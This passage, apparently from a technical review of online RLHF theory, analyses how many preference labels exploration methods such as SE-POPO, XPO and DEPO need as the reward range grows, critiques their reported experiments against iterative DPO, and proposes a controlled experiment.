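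After n labels the total is at most nD, even if the learner uses earlier labels to decide whether to test a or b next. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, a standard result in statistics, the learner's error probabilities in the two cases then add up to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-nD}$. Keeping both below 5% requires nD to be at least log 5, so

$$n \;\ge\; 0.19\,e^{R}.$$

That is about 30 labels at R = 5, 4,200 at R = 10 and 93 million at R = 20. No exploration bonus can avoid this limit, because the limit depends only on what the labels contain. Chen and colleagues also accept that their own inner routine, POPO, would still need exponentially many rounds to find a good policy if it were run once against a weak starting model.

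A real starting model sometimes writes a good answer, which weakens the bound considerably. Suppose it writes a and b with probability q each. Some comparisons then pair the learner's a with the comparator's b. At a gap of 2, such a pair has a divergence of about 1.5, roughly 4,000 times that of a pair with the poor answer at R = 10. If q is 1%, the lower bound falls from 4,200 rounds to about 100.

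The lower bound that Li and Yan prove for optimistic methods with this comparator, such as XPO in its theory, has the same form. With constant probability, such a method stays short of the best policy for

$$\min\big\{1/q,\; \tfrac12 e^{R_{\max}}\big\}$$

rounds. The exponential therefore matters only if the starting model almost never writes the good answers. The printed proof has a small slip, since it uses a reward gap of R_max − 1 where the example has R_max − 2. Correcting it reduces the stated probability of failure, 1/64, by at most a factor of about ten and leaves the exponential intact.

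The calculation also depends on there being three reward levels. If one of a and b is right, with reward R, and the other is as wrong as the comparator's answer, each label has a divergence of at least about 0.69 for large R, so a few labels are enough.

### When the learner can choose both answers

For a finite list of answers, a simple tournament shows that the exponential factor isn't intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, although Xie and colleagues described it that way.

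1. Make any answer the champion.
2. Compare the champion with the next answer on the list n times.
3. Replace the champion if the challenger wins clearly more than half of those comparisons.
4. Continue until every answer has had a turn.

Suppose the goal is an answer within 0.5 reward units of the best. A challenger that is better by 0.5 wins 62% of the time, and one that is no better wins at most 50%. With the threshold at 56%, about 1,000 comparisons separate these cases reliably enough for a list of 100 answers. The tournament then finds a suitable answer with 95% probability after about 100,000 comparisons, whether the reward range is 1 or 100. A wider range doesn't require more comparisons because a challenger that is better by 10 is easier to recognise than one that is better by 0.5, and the tournament doesn't need to measure the size of the difference.

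The lower bound for a stuck comparator doesn't apply because the learner can compare a and b directly. Three such comparisons identify the better one 96% of the time for any R.

In this setting, which researchers call a dueling bandit, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. The tournament needs a number of comparisons proportional to the number of answers, so it is useless for free text. It remains hard to avoid an exponential number of comparisons without trying every answer.

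Li and Yan's own algorithm goes part of the way. It draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and it measures optimism relative to the latest policy instead of a fixed one. If there are A possible answers and no KL penalty, its regret is at most of order

$$\big(A^{3/2}R_{\max}^{3/2} + A^2R_{\max}\big)\sqrt T,$$

ignoring logarithms. This is polynomial in everything, but it still contains the number of answers. With a penalty, regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to √T at β = 0.1 and $T^{2/3}$ at β = 1.

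Poor coverage loosens this algorithm's bound only slightly when β is small. If the starting model gives a clearly worse answer up to 10,000 times the probability of the better one, the bound grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power β, which is about 2.5 at β = 0.1. Li and Yan conjecture, but don't prove, that any method must accept a slower rate in T to avoid the exponential. Their theorem covers only a single prompt.

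### Does any lower bound cover self-sampled DPO?

Two published lower bounds come close to covering ordinary self-sampled DPO for large reward ranges, but neither does.

The lower bound from Xie and colleagues does apply to online and iterative DPO, but it is exponential in 1/β and does not come from enlarging the reward range.

Li and Yan's other lower bound shows that VPO can fail for about $\tfrac12 e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds in the earlier example, where the first samples miss the best answer. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learner allows, while the true rewards are only 0 and 1. The bonus raises the estimated rewards of the two inferior answers to that limit, and the best answer goes untested. Because the exponent depends on the learner's limit rather than on the true rewards, this bound is not the missing result. The proof also needs a positive bonus, so it doesn't apply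 to plain DPO.

A similar failure is possible without the bonus if DPO fits its data exactly. Suppose two answers have rewards 0 and 1, the starting model writes them equally often, and the learner considers reward gaps up to R. The first label comparing them has a 27% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, fitting it exactly gives the worse answer an advantage of R, and the better answer's probability falls to about $e^{-R/\beta}$. With R = 10 and β = 1, the better answer then takes about 11,000 rounds on average to reappear.

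This example covers self-sampled DPO, but it depends on an unreliable judge. If the true reward gap were 10, the first label would be wrong only about once in 22,000 labels. Early stopping and shared parameters would also weaken the effect in real training.

Saturation is less clearly a problem for self-sampling, because if a model often writes both the good and the best answer, the two will be compared with each other. Neither paper shows or rules out that near-certain preferences make self-sampled DPO need exponentially many labels. The claim that all earlier algorithms scale exponentially is therefore established only for some of them, and part of that support comes from a paper that appeared seven months later.

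### The same constant in logistic bandits

Statisticians encountered this problem before it arose in language models. In a logistic bandit, a learner picks one option and sees either success or failure. The probability of success is σ(s), where s is the option's hidden score. Comparing every answer with the same fixed opponent is a logistic bandit in which a win counts as a success.

In the literature, κ is one over the smallest slope of the sigmoid. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* defines the same constant for pairwise comparisons, and its 2025 analysis mentions a case where κ exceeds 22,028, the value at a gap of 10.

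Early guarantees for logistic bandits grew as κ√T. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, removed κ from the leading term. *UCB-based Algorithms for Multinomial Logistic Regression Bandits* (2021) gives their bound as

$$d\sqrt T\,\log T + \kappa d^2\log^2 T,$$

where d is the number of features. The second term grows slowly with T, but it starts out enormous. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) points out that the improvement appears only once T exceeds about κ². At a gap of 10, that is 485 million rounds.

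The same paper also proves a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{T/\kappa}$, with a matching upper bound in favourable cases. In these bounds, larger κ makes regret smaller, despite the problems saturation causes, because regret in a logistic bandit counts lost successes. If every reasonable option succeeds 99.99% of the time, a learner that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing.

That is preference regret against a fixed opponent. Converting it to reward regret in the saturated region means dividing by the slope, or multiplying by κ:

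$$\kappa \cdot d\sqrt{T/\kappa} = d\sqrt{\kappa T}.$$

Getting within ε of the best reward then takes about κd²/ε² comparisons, which grows as $e^R$, the same rate as in the lower bound for a fixed comparator. Removing κ from the leading term of a logistic bandit bound doesn't remove the exponential dependence on R from RLHF if the goal is high reward and the comparator never changes.

The comparison does show how loose some RLHF bounds are. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves reward regret of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, so the number of preference comparisons it needs also grows as $e^R$, while XPO's grows as $e^{4R}$. At R = 10, these differ by a factor of about 10 trillion, and no known property of the problem explains the difference.

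*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) falls between the two. Its method, PbPO, trains the policy to maximise its advantage over the previous round's policy under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. In each pair, one answer comes from the previous policy and the other from a policy chosen to make the comparison uncertain. The regret over K rounds is at most of order κd√K, so on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons are enough to bring the average regret down to ε.

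Jia also proves that every algorithm must have regret of at least order d√K, and calls the upper bound nearly optimal. The two bounds differ by a factor of κ, which is about 22,000 when the gap is 10. The lower bound contains no exponential, so it can't show that the exponential in the upper bound is necessary. PbPO's comparator improves every round, but κ remains because it depends on the largest gap the reward model allows between any two answers, even answers the algorithm never compares.

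### The guarantees side by side

The table gives the factor by which the number of comparisons grows with the reward range. These factors leave out constants and multiply different quantities, so they aren't estimates of how many labels a method needs.

| Method | Growth with range R | Factor at R = 10 | Effect of β | Dimension and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling, extended from rewards in [0, 1] | $e^{2R+2R/\beta}$ | 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 1 | Exponential in 1/β | Logarithm of the number of candidate rewards |
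| VPO (R is the length of the reward parameters) | $e^{4R+2R/\beta}$ | 10²⁶ at β = 1 | Exponential in 1/β | Features, and coverage by the starting model |
| XPO | $e^{4R}$ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | No exponential | Coverability |
| PbPO | $e^{2R}$ | 490 million | None in the bound | d² |
| *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* | $e^{R}$ | 22,000 | None in the bound | d³ |
| Li and Yan, no penalty | R³ or R² | 1,000 or 100 | A larger β slows learning | A³ with R³, A⁴ with R² |
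| SE-POPO | R⁷ | 10 million | β must shrink towards zero | d, and KL divergence from the starting model |

The greedy row is the extension derived earlier from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* and the sharper analysis by Wang and colleagues. The table omits DEPO because Zhang and colleagues bound its win-rate shortfall but don't convert it into reward.

At R = 10, SE-POPO's factor of R⁷ is 10 million, about 450 times larger than $e^{10}$, which is about 22,000. R⁷ is larger than $e^R$ for R between about 1.2 and 21.5, the two solutions of R = 7 log R. At a gap of 21.5, the judge makes one mistake in about 2 billion comparisons, which is more reliable than any human judge or reward model.

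The polynomial range factor in SE-POPO's bound is smaller than XPO's $e^{4R}$ at every R. It becomes smaller than $e^{2R}$ above R = 6.6, where the judge is wrong about once in 740 comparisons. It doesn't improve on the best exponential bounds at any realistic level of certainty.

Constants push the crossing point further out. The lemma that converts win rate into reward contains a factor of 20, which appears squared in the sample complexity. Multiplying R⁷ by the resulting factor of 400 moves its upper crossing with $e^R$ from R = 21.5 to about 30.

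Neither curve describes how the algorithms behave in practice. R⁷ is itself an upper bound, so SE-POPO may need far fewer comparisons. The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, an algorithm can keep the number of comparisons polynomial in R without listing every answer.

### What SE-POPO's bound leaves in other terms

The exponential cost is avoided largely by assuming that win probabilities are linear in d known features of a pair of answers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that a 2022 analysis had already avoided κ by assuming a linear preference model, though in a setting other than language models.

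In a task with one right answer among n possible ones, the assumption holds exactly. If y is right, it beats any wrong answer with probability σ(R), and two wrong answers tie. The win probability is therefore

$$P(y \succ y') = \tfrac12 + \big(\sigma(R)-\tfrac12\big)\big(\mathbf 1[y\text{ right}] - \mathbf 1[y'\text{ right}]\big).$$

One feature per answer is enough, so d is about n, or about 1,000 for the final answer to an AIME question. The difficulty of finding the right answer remains, but it now appears in d.

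With several levels of quality, features of single answers no longer work. In the example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, the good and best answers beat the poor one by almost the same margin. A model that adds and subtracts a fixed amount for each answer would therefore predict a near tie between the good and best answers, but the best one wins 88% of the time. The features have to describe pairs, and without further structure there may be about n²/2 of them, or 500,000 for a list of 1,000 answers. This means d can become much larger in tasks with several levels, which are also the only tasks where saturation is a problem.

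A language model's internal features might describe preferences with a much smaller d, but nobody has measured whether they do when judges are nearly certain. Nobody has estimated the appendix's more general complexity measure in that case either.

The reward range, R_max, is also a worst case, because it has to cover the largest reward gap on any prompt, including the gap between a good proof and gibberish. A developer would have to know or overestimate R_max to set the number of POPO runs.

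The KL penalty causes a bigger problem. Before it lets β shrink, the proof bounds the final shortfall by a statistical error plus a term of order

$$\beta R_{\max}^3 C_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is again the best policy's divergence from the starting model, about 9.2 if the starting model writes the best answer once in 10,000 attempts. With R_max = 10, keeping this term below 0.1 requires β of about 0.00001. At β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the term is 920, while no policy can fall short by more than 10. The theorem therefore says nothing about the β that Chen and colleagues used.

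The simplified bonus needs an even stronger condition. Its guarantee replaces $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ with the largest such divergence over all candidate reward functions, including wrong ones. Suppose one candidate's highest-scoring answer is a 100-token string that the starting model is no more likely to produce than a random token generator. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the divergence is about 1,080, and β would have to be more than a hundred times smaller still.

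DPO represents a reward gap as β times the change in log-odds, so such small values of β require very large changes. To represent a gap of 10 at β = 0.00001, training would have to change the log-odds by a million, or an average of 10,000 per token for a 100-token answer. The theorem assumes that every update finds the exact optimum of a non-convex objective at this setting, but ordinary gradient training of a language model would fall far short of that optimum.

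## What experiments show against iterative DPO

Because the guarantees don't cover the settings used in practice, the case for exploration bonuses depends on whether they beat iterative DPO in real training runs. Chen and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons. They trained Llama-3-8B-SFT for three rounds on general chat and instruction prompts from UltraFeedback, using the reward model GRM-Llama3-8B as the judge. DPO, XPO and SE-POPO ran in the same loop and differed only in the bonus, so the results don't test SE-POPO's outer loop.

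The trained models were tested on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and public benchmarks. The judge used in training also picked the winning answers on the first two sets of prompts. The public benchmarks used their own scoring, usually with GPT-4o as the judge for chat.

| After round three | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, win rate | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
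| AlpacaEval prompts, training judge, win rate | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench, conversation score out of 10 | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 77.6% | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 31.3% | 31.0% | 31.9% |

A length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. These figures all come from the February 2025 preprint, which has no error bars. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, repeats the claim that SE-POPO is more sample-efficient than both kinds of baseline.

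### A small lead on the cleanest test

SE-POPO's largest lead over DPO is 4.0 points, on the public AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. But Chen and colleagues give public benchmarks little weight because they use a different judge from the one in training, a mismatch they consider rare in practice. On their preferred tests, SE-POPO leads DPO by about one point. It leads XPO by 0.3 points on held-out prompts.

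The preprint claims in its introduction that SE-POPO wins by a large margin on all benchmarks, but the reported results are closer to the weaker claim in its conclusion, that SE-POPO can "match and sometimes outperform" existing methods.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. If the errors of two models were independent, a 4-point difference between them would be about 1.7 times its standard error. The errors are probably correlated, because both models answer the same prompts, and that would make the difference more convincing. But this calculation accounts only for the choice of prompts and not for variation between training runs, which could be just as large.

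Tuning also favours the bonus methods. Chen and colleagues tried five bonus weights in the first round and picked the one that performed best on AlpacaEval. DPO has no such weight, so it was not tuned in this way. If all five settings were equally good and their measured scores varied with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five would score about 1.2 points above average by chance. The effect on the third-round scores is probably smaller, because the search covered only the first round. The held-out prompts were not used to choose the weight, which is another reason they are the better test.

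The best weight for SE-POPO was 0.1, the largest value tested. A larger weight might have done better, so the experiment may understate how well the method can perform.

The held-out win rates allow a rough estimate of how many labels the bonus saved. DPO reached 66.6% after two rounds and 72.4% after three, while SE-POPO reached 68.2% and 73.3%. If win rates rose steadily within each round, SE-POPO would have matched DPO's second-round result with about 14% fewer labels and its third-round result with about 6% fewer. Those savings would be useful if they held up, but they are far smaller than the exponential difference between the bounds.

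This is unsurprising, because the experiment barely tests the large reward gaps that the theory is about. If the opponent on held-out prompts was the starting model and every prompt had the same reward gap, a 73% win rate would imply a gap of 1.0, where the sigmoid is still steep. Some prompts may have had much larger gaps, but Chen and colleagues don't report results by gap.

### How strong the bonus was

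In the first round, the bonuses in SE-POPO and XPO start out much weaker than the DPO loss they modify. At the start of any round, the DPO loss pushes down the log-probability of each losing answer with a gradient of β/2, or 0.05. At the start of the first round, the gradient of SE-POPO's bonus is only 5% as large, and that of XPO's bonus is 2% as large.

The DPO gradient shrinks as the model learns to rank a pair correctly, so the exploration bonus can matter more later in a round. Still, all three methods are mostly iterative DPO, so very different models would be surprising.

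No method had a bonus in the third round, so any lead at the end must come from the weights and answers that the first two rounds produced. SE-POPO's held-out lead over DPO grew from 0.1 points after the first round to 1.7 after the second, then shrank to 1.0 after the third, when the bonus was off. One run per method is too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign here that early exploration leads to faster learning later.

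The preprint is unclear about which answer the bonus acts on. Its pseudocode applies the bonus to the second of the two sampled answers, which is the preferred one about half the time. The accompanying text says that the preferred answers stand in for fresh samples from the current policy. On one reading, the rejected answers are then the comparator's, and the bonus would lower their probability. DPO already does this, so the bonus would act more like a slightly stronger penalty on rejected answers than like exploration.

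### No difference on questions with one right answer

The method is motivated by questions with an objectively correct answer, but the model was trained on chat prompts. GSM8K and GPQA measure whether that training changed the model's ability to answer such questions. They can't show how well a method learns from near-certain labels, because the training data weren't selected to include them.

The differences on these benchmarks are also small. Judging by the percentages, SE-POPO solved one more of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems than DPO did, and XPO solved nine more than DPO. On the 448 questions of GPQA, SE-POPO answered three more correctly than DPO, and XPO answered one fewer. The standard errors are about 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on GPQA, so neither benchmark shows which method is better.

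Chen and colleagues used nine such academic benchmarks in all. In the third round, SE-POPO had the best score on four, XPO on three and DPO on two. (In their text, they write that DPO was best on three and XPO on two.) DPO and SE-POPO both averaged 59.0 over the nine benchmarks, and XPO averaged 59.1.

Training affected scores much more than the choice of method did. The starting model scored 71.8% on GSM8K, and all three methods raised that by about six points. On GPQA, it scored 32.4%, slightly better than any of the models after three rounds of training. Chen and colleagues use these benchmarks to argue that their bonus does no extra harm to reasoning, and the results support that.

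### Longer answers while the bonus is on

The measured lengths support the earlier concern that these bonuses encourage longer answers.

| Average length on AlpacaEval 2 | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,182 | 1,182 | 1,182 |
| Round one | 1,645 | 1,674 (+2%) | 1,797 (+9%) |
| Round two | 2,045 | 2,200 (+8%) | 2,302 (+13%) |
| Round three, no bonus | 2,257 | 2,346 (+4%) | 2,358 (+4%) |

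The percentages are relative to DPO in the same round. After two rounds, SE-POPO's answers were 13% longer than DPO's. The difference narrowed in the third round, when the bonus was off. Chen and colleagues call the effect slight, which is fair for the finished models but less so after two rounds.

Plain iterative DPO caused most of the growth in answer length. It nearly doubled the length of the starting model's answers, and the exploration bonus added a smaller increase.

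Length can't easily explain SE-POPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2, because that win rate is adjusted for length. It could explain part of the smaller leads under the training judge, whose win rates aren't adjusted. If the reward model scores longer answers even slightly higher, SE-POPO would have had an advantage in the second round, where its lead on held-out prompts was largest. In the SELM experiments described earlier, a similar bonus didn't consistently lengthen answers, so the effect may depend on the judge and the strength of the bonus.

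### Changing the comparator matters more

The earlier test of comparators used plain iterative DPO. In that test, taking the second answer from the current model instead of the starting model raised the third-round win rate by only 1.8 points. Assuming the two average rewards were printed in each other's places, it also raised the average reward by 2.6, from −2.63 to −0.02.

Two further details confirm the swap. Chen and colleagues write that the rewards barely moved between rounds two and three when the starting model supplied the second answer, and moved much more under self-sampling, but the printed values have the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues list −4.09 and −2.63 for training against the starting model in rounds two and three, which agrees with the corrected order.

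The effect on reward is about four times as large as that of adding SE-POPO's bonus, which raised the average reward on AlpacaEval prompts from −0.02 to 0.61. This is the preprint's best evidence for its explanation of why comparisons fail. However, the winning version is ordinary iterative DPO, so the test gives good reason to replace a weak opponent but none to add a bonus.

It is also unclear which model these win rates were measured against. Chen and colleagues say it was the starting model. But their main results, which contain almost the same figures for DPO on the AlpacaEval prompts, give the starting model a win rate of 29.5%, and a model should win about half the time against itself. The starting model's row may be wrong, because it also lists an average reward of 71.57, while every other reward lies between −7 and 1. If the opponent was a different model, the win rates don't show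 how often the trained models beat the starting model, and the link to saturation becomes indirect.

How the judge produces labels also matters. The experiment builds on code from Dong and colleagues, whose recipe picks the answer with the higher reward-model score as the winner. If Chen and colleagues labelled pairs the same way, the judge always preferred the higher-scoring answer, however small the gap. The learner would then be trained as if the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, even though the judge had not generated them that way. Comparisons that the starting model's answer always loses would still be uninformative, but simply because their result is known in advance rather than because of the sigmoid's slope.

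### The baseline could be stronger

Xie and colleagues tested XPO in a similar loop and called the evaluation preliminary. They took the starting model, prompts and preference model from Dong and colleagues, and ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts. Their main baseline was the same loop with the bonus set to zero.

This is a fair way to isolate the bonus, but it doesn't test the strongest form of iterative DPO. Xie and colleagues made each training pair from only two answers, while Dong and colleagues picked the best and worst of eight. Xie and colleagues describe the larger sample as a heuristic form of exploration. A rare good answer is about four times as likely to appear in eight samples as in two. Sampling eight also requires more generation and judging, so a fair comparison has to count both.

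Chen and colleagues also used two answers per prompt for every method. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a bonus still helps a developer who already samples eight answers and selects from them. Simply sampling more might find the same answers, at least when they aren't extremely rare.

Other differences in the training setup can affect the score more than the exploration bonus does. Dong and colleagues reached 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with iterative DPO, and Chen and colleagues reached 36.1%, although both groups report 10.2% for the model before preference training. The two groups used different judges, and they selected pairs and handled the reference policy differently. Together, these differences accounted for 4.8 points, while SE-POPO's bonus added 4.0.

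Xie and colleagues also report that iterative DPO without the bonus got noticeably worse in part of their evaluation. Chen and colleagues later compared XPO and DPO and didn't see this difference. Both methods improved on GSM8K and lost about a point on each of GPQA and ARC-Challenge.

### DEPO's results are not an independent replication

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and SE-POPO, which they list as POPO. They used the same prompts, judge and number of rounds as Chen and colleagues, and they report a ± value for most results. Their study appears to provide what the field lacks, a repeat of the comparison by a second group that measures its uncertainty.

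| After round three | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, win rate | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 74.1 ± 0.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 78.4 ± 0.5 | 77.6 ± 0.5 | 78.4 ± 0.4 |
| GPQA | 31.2 ± 0.7 | 31.0 ± 0.6 | 31.9 ± 0.6 | 32.5 ± 0.5 |

But the baselines probably aren't fresh training runs, because their results are too similar to those of Chen and colleagues. Both papers give 18 average rewards for the three older methods, and 13 of them agree to two decimal places. The ± values on those rewards are between 0.10 and 0.37, and fresh runs with that much variation would almost never agree so often. It is also unclear from the description of the experiments whether the ± values come from repeated training, repeated sampling of answers or something else.

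DEPO's lead over SE-POPO depends on the value of β. Its results in the main comparison match those that Zhang and colleagues list for β = 0.03 in a separate test. At β = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the lead disappears.

| Round three, AlpacaEval prompts | β | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, from Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | 91.3% | −0.02 |
| SE-POPO, from Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.61 |
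| DEPO | 0.1 | 92.3% | 0.59 |
| DEPO | 0.03 | 92.8% | 0.66 |

DPO and SE-POPO might also improve at β = 0.03. Without runs of both methods at that value, the comparison mixes the effect of DEPO's bonus with the effect of a weaker KL penalty.

Results are just as sensitive to the strength of the bonus. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of α and obtained average rewards of −1.06, −0.57, 0.66 and −1.33 on the AlpacaEval prompts. Three of the four did worse than plain DPO, which has no bonus and scored −0.02. The weakest bonus also did worse than the next weakest, which is odd because results should approach DPO's as the bonus shrinks to zero. Noise between runs is a natural explanation, and if it is that large, it could also account for the advantage of the best setting.

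Zhang and colleagues report two very different rewards for what should be the same DEPO configuration, which also suggests that the results are noisy. When they tested DEPO with both answers from the current model, which is their default, the third-round reward was 0.21, but the main comparison lists 0.66. The 0.45 difference is much larger than DEPO's lead of 0.06 over SE-POPO.

They also tried to measure exploration directly by calculating how widely the collected comparisons spread over the 512 dimensions of their feature space. They report that DPO's pairs had an effective dimension equal to 73% of the total, against 81% for DEPO, and that ten directions contained 69% of DPO's variation. The two DPO figures can't both be right under the paper's formula. If ten directions hold 69% of the variation, the effective dimension is at most 10/0.69², or about 21, which is 4% of 512. The same problem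 affects all four methods, so this measurement can't show whether any bonus broadened exploration.

### A coding test with checkable answers

In the coding experiment, where test results determined the labels, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on part of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and evaluated it on problems outside the training set.

| Solved on the first attempt | Easy | Medium | Hard |
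|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| SE-POPO | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

This comparison is the closest one here to the setting that motivates SE-POPO. Yet SE-POPO beat DPO by only 0.5 to 0.6 points and was slightly behind XPO on every level, so a bonus on win rate had no visible advantage over a bonus on reward.

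DEPO's lead is much larger on the easy and medium problems. This lead would be the most encouraging result for active exploration if it held up, but these scores have no ± values. If a difficulty level had 100 test problems, the standard error of a score near 60% would be about 5 points. The starting model also solved a smaller share of medium problems than of hard ones, which suggests that at least one level is small or unusual.

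The cause of DEPO's lead is also uncertain. If the code uses the formula as printed, with its reversed sign, the gain may come from keeping known answers likely rather than from exploration.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In the simulations described earlier, researchers set the hidden reward, but they use only a few answers and the rewards never span a wide range. The language-model experiments use realistic answers, but nobody sets the reward range or knows how often the judge should err. A better experiment would combine real answers from a language model with a reward that the researcher defines.

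An experiment can use maths questions and a simple formatting rule, with a program checking both the final answer and the format. A wrong answer gets reward 0, a right answer in the wrong format gets R − 2, and a right answer in the right format gets R. For each pair of answers, the program computes the reward gap and draws the preference label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The researcher can set R to 3, 6 or 10 without changing the questions, the answers or the 2-point reward gap between the two kinds of right answer.

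A second version would give every right answer the same reward. Saturation should then cause almost no trouble, even at R = 10, and the remaining difficulty would be finding right answers. The experiment should also group the questions by the starting model's pass rate, for example 20%, 2% and below 0.1%.

Experiments have to vary the bonus separately from the comparator, the model that supplies the second answer. The method can use no bonus, XPO's bonus or SE-POPO's. The comparator can be the starting model, the current model or a model updated only at the end of each run. These choices give nine methods, including ordinary iterative DPO and SE-POPO as its theorem describes it. Existing experiments cover only a few of them.

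| Change to the method | Where the theory predicts a benefit |
|---|---|
| A stronger comparator | Three reward levels, with a benefit that grows with R |
| An exploration bonus | Low pass rates, whatever the value of R |
| A win-rate bonus in place of a reward bonus | Large R, where false reward gaps are hard to detect |
| Any of these | Little benefit at a pass rate of 20% with two reward levels |

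The experiment should compare the methods' true reward at the same label budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels per question. For a comparator stuck on poor answers, the earlier lower bound was about 30 labels at R = 5 and 4,200 at R = 10, so a budget of 1,000 falls between the two. No known bound predicts what happens as R grows when the current model supplies both answers, so testing that case would be the most informative part of the experiment. A program produces the labels with almost no compute, but generating answers does take compute, so the number of generated answers should be counted separately.

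Plain DPO should get as much tuning as competing methods, including a version that samples eight answers and trains on the best and worst. Researchers should choose all settings on questions that are not in the final test, keep β the same across methods, and report answer lengths in every round.

The number of training runs needed to compare two methods depends on how large the difference between them is. If the win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, roughly the size of the ± values that Zhang and colleagues report, it would take about six runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting the 0.3-point difference between XPO and SE-POPO on held-out prompts would take more than 50 runs of each.

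The full design would need hundreds of runs, too many for most university laboratories to do with an 8-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues used four A100 GPUs for their experiments. A first version could use a much smaller model and cross only two bonuses, two comparators and two values of R, with six runs of each combination, for 48 runs. A small model would answer fewer hard questions correctly, so the researchers would have to choose easier questions to get the same pass rates.
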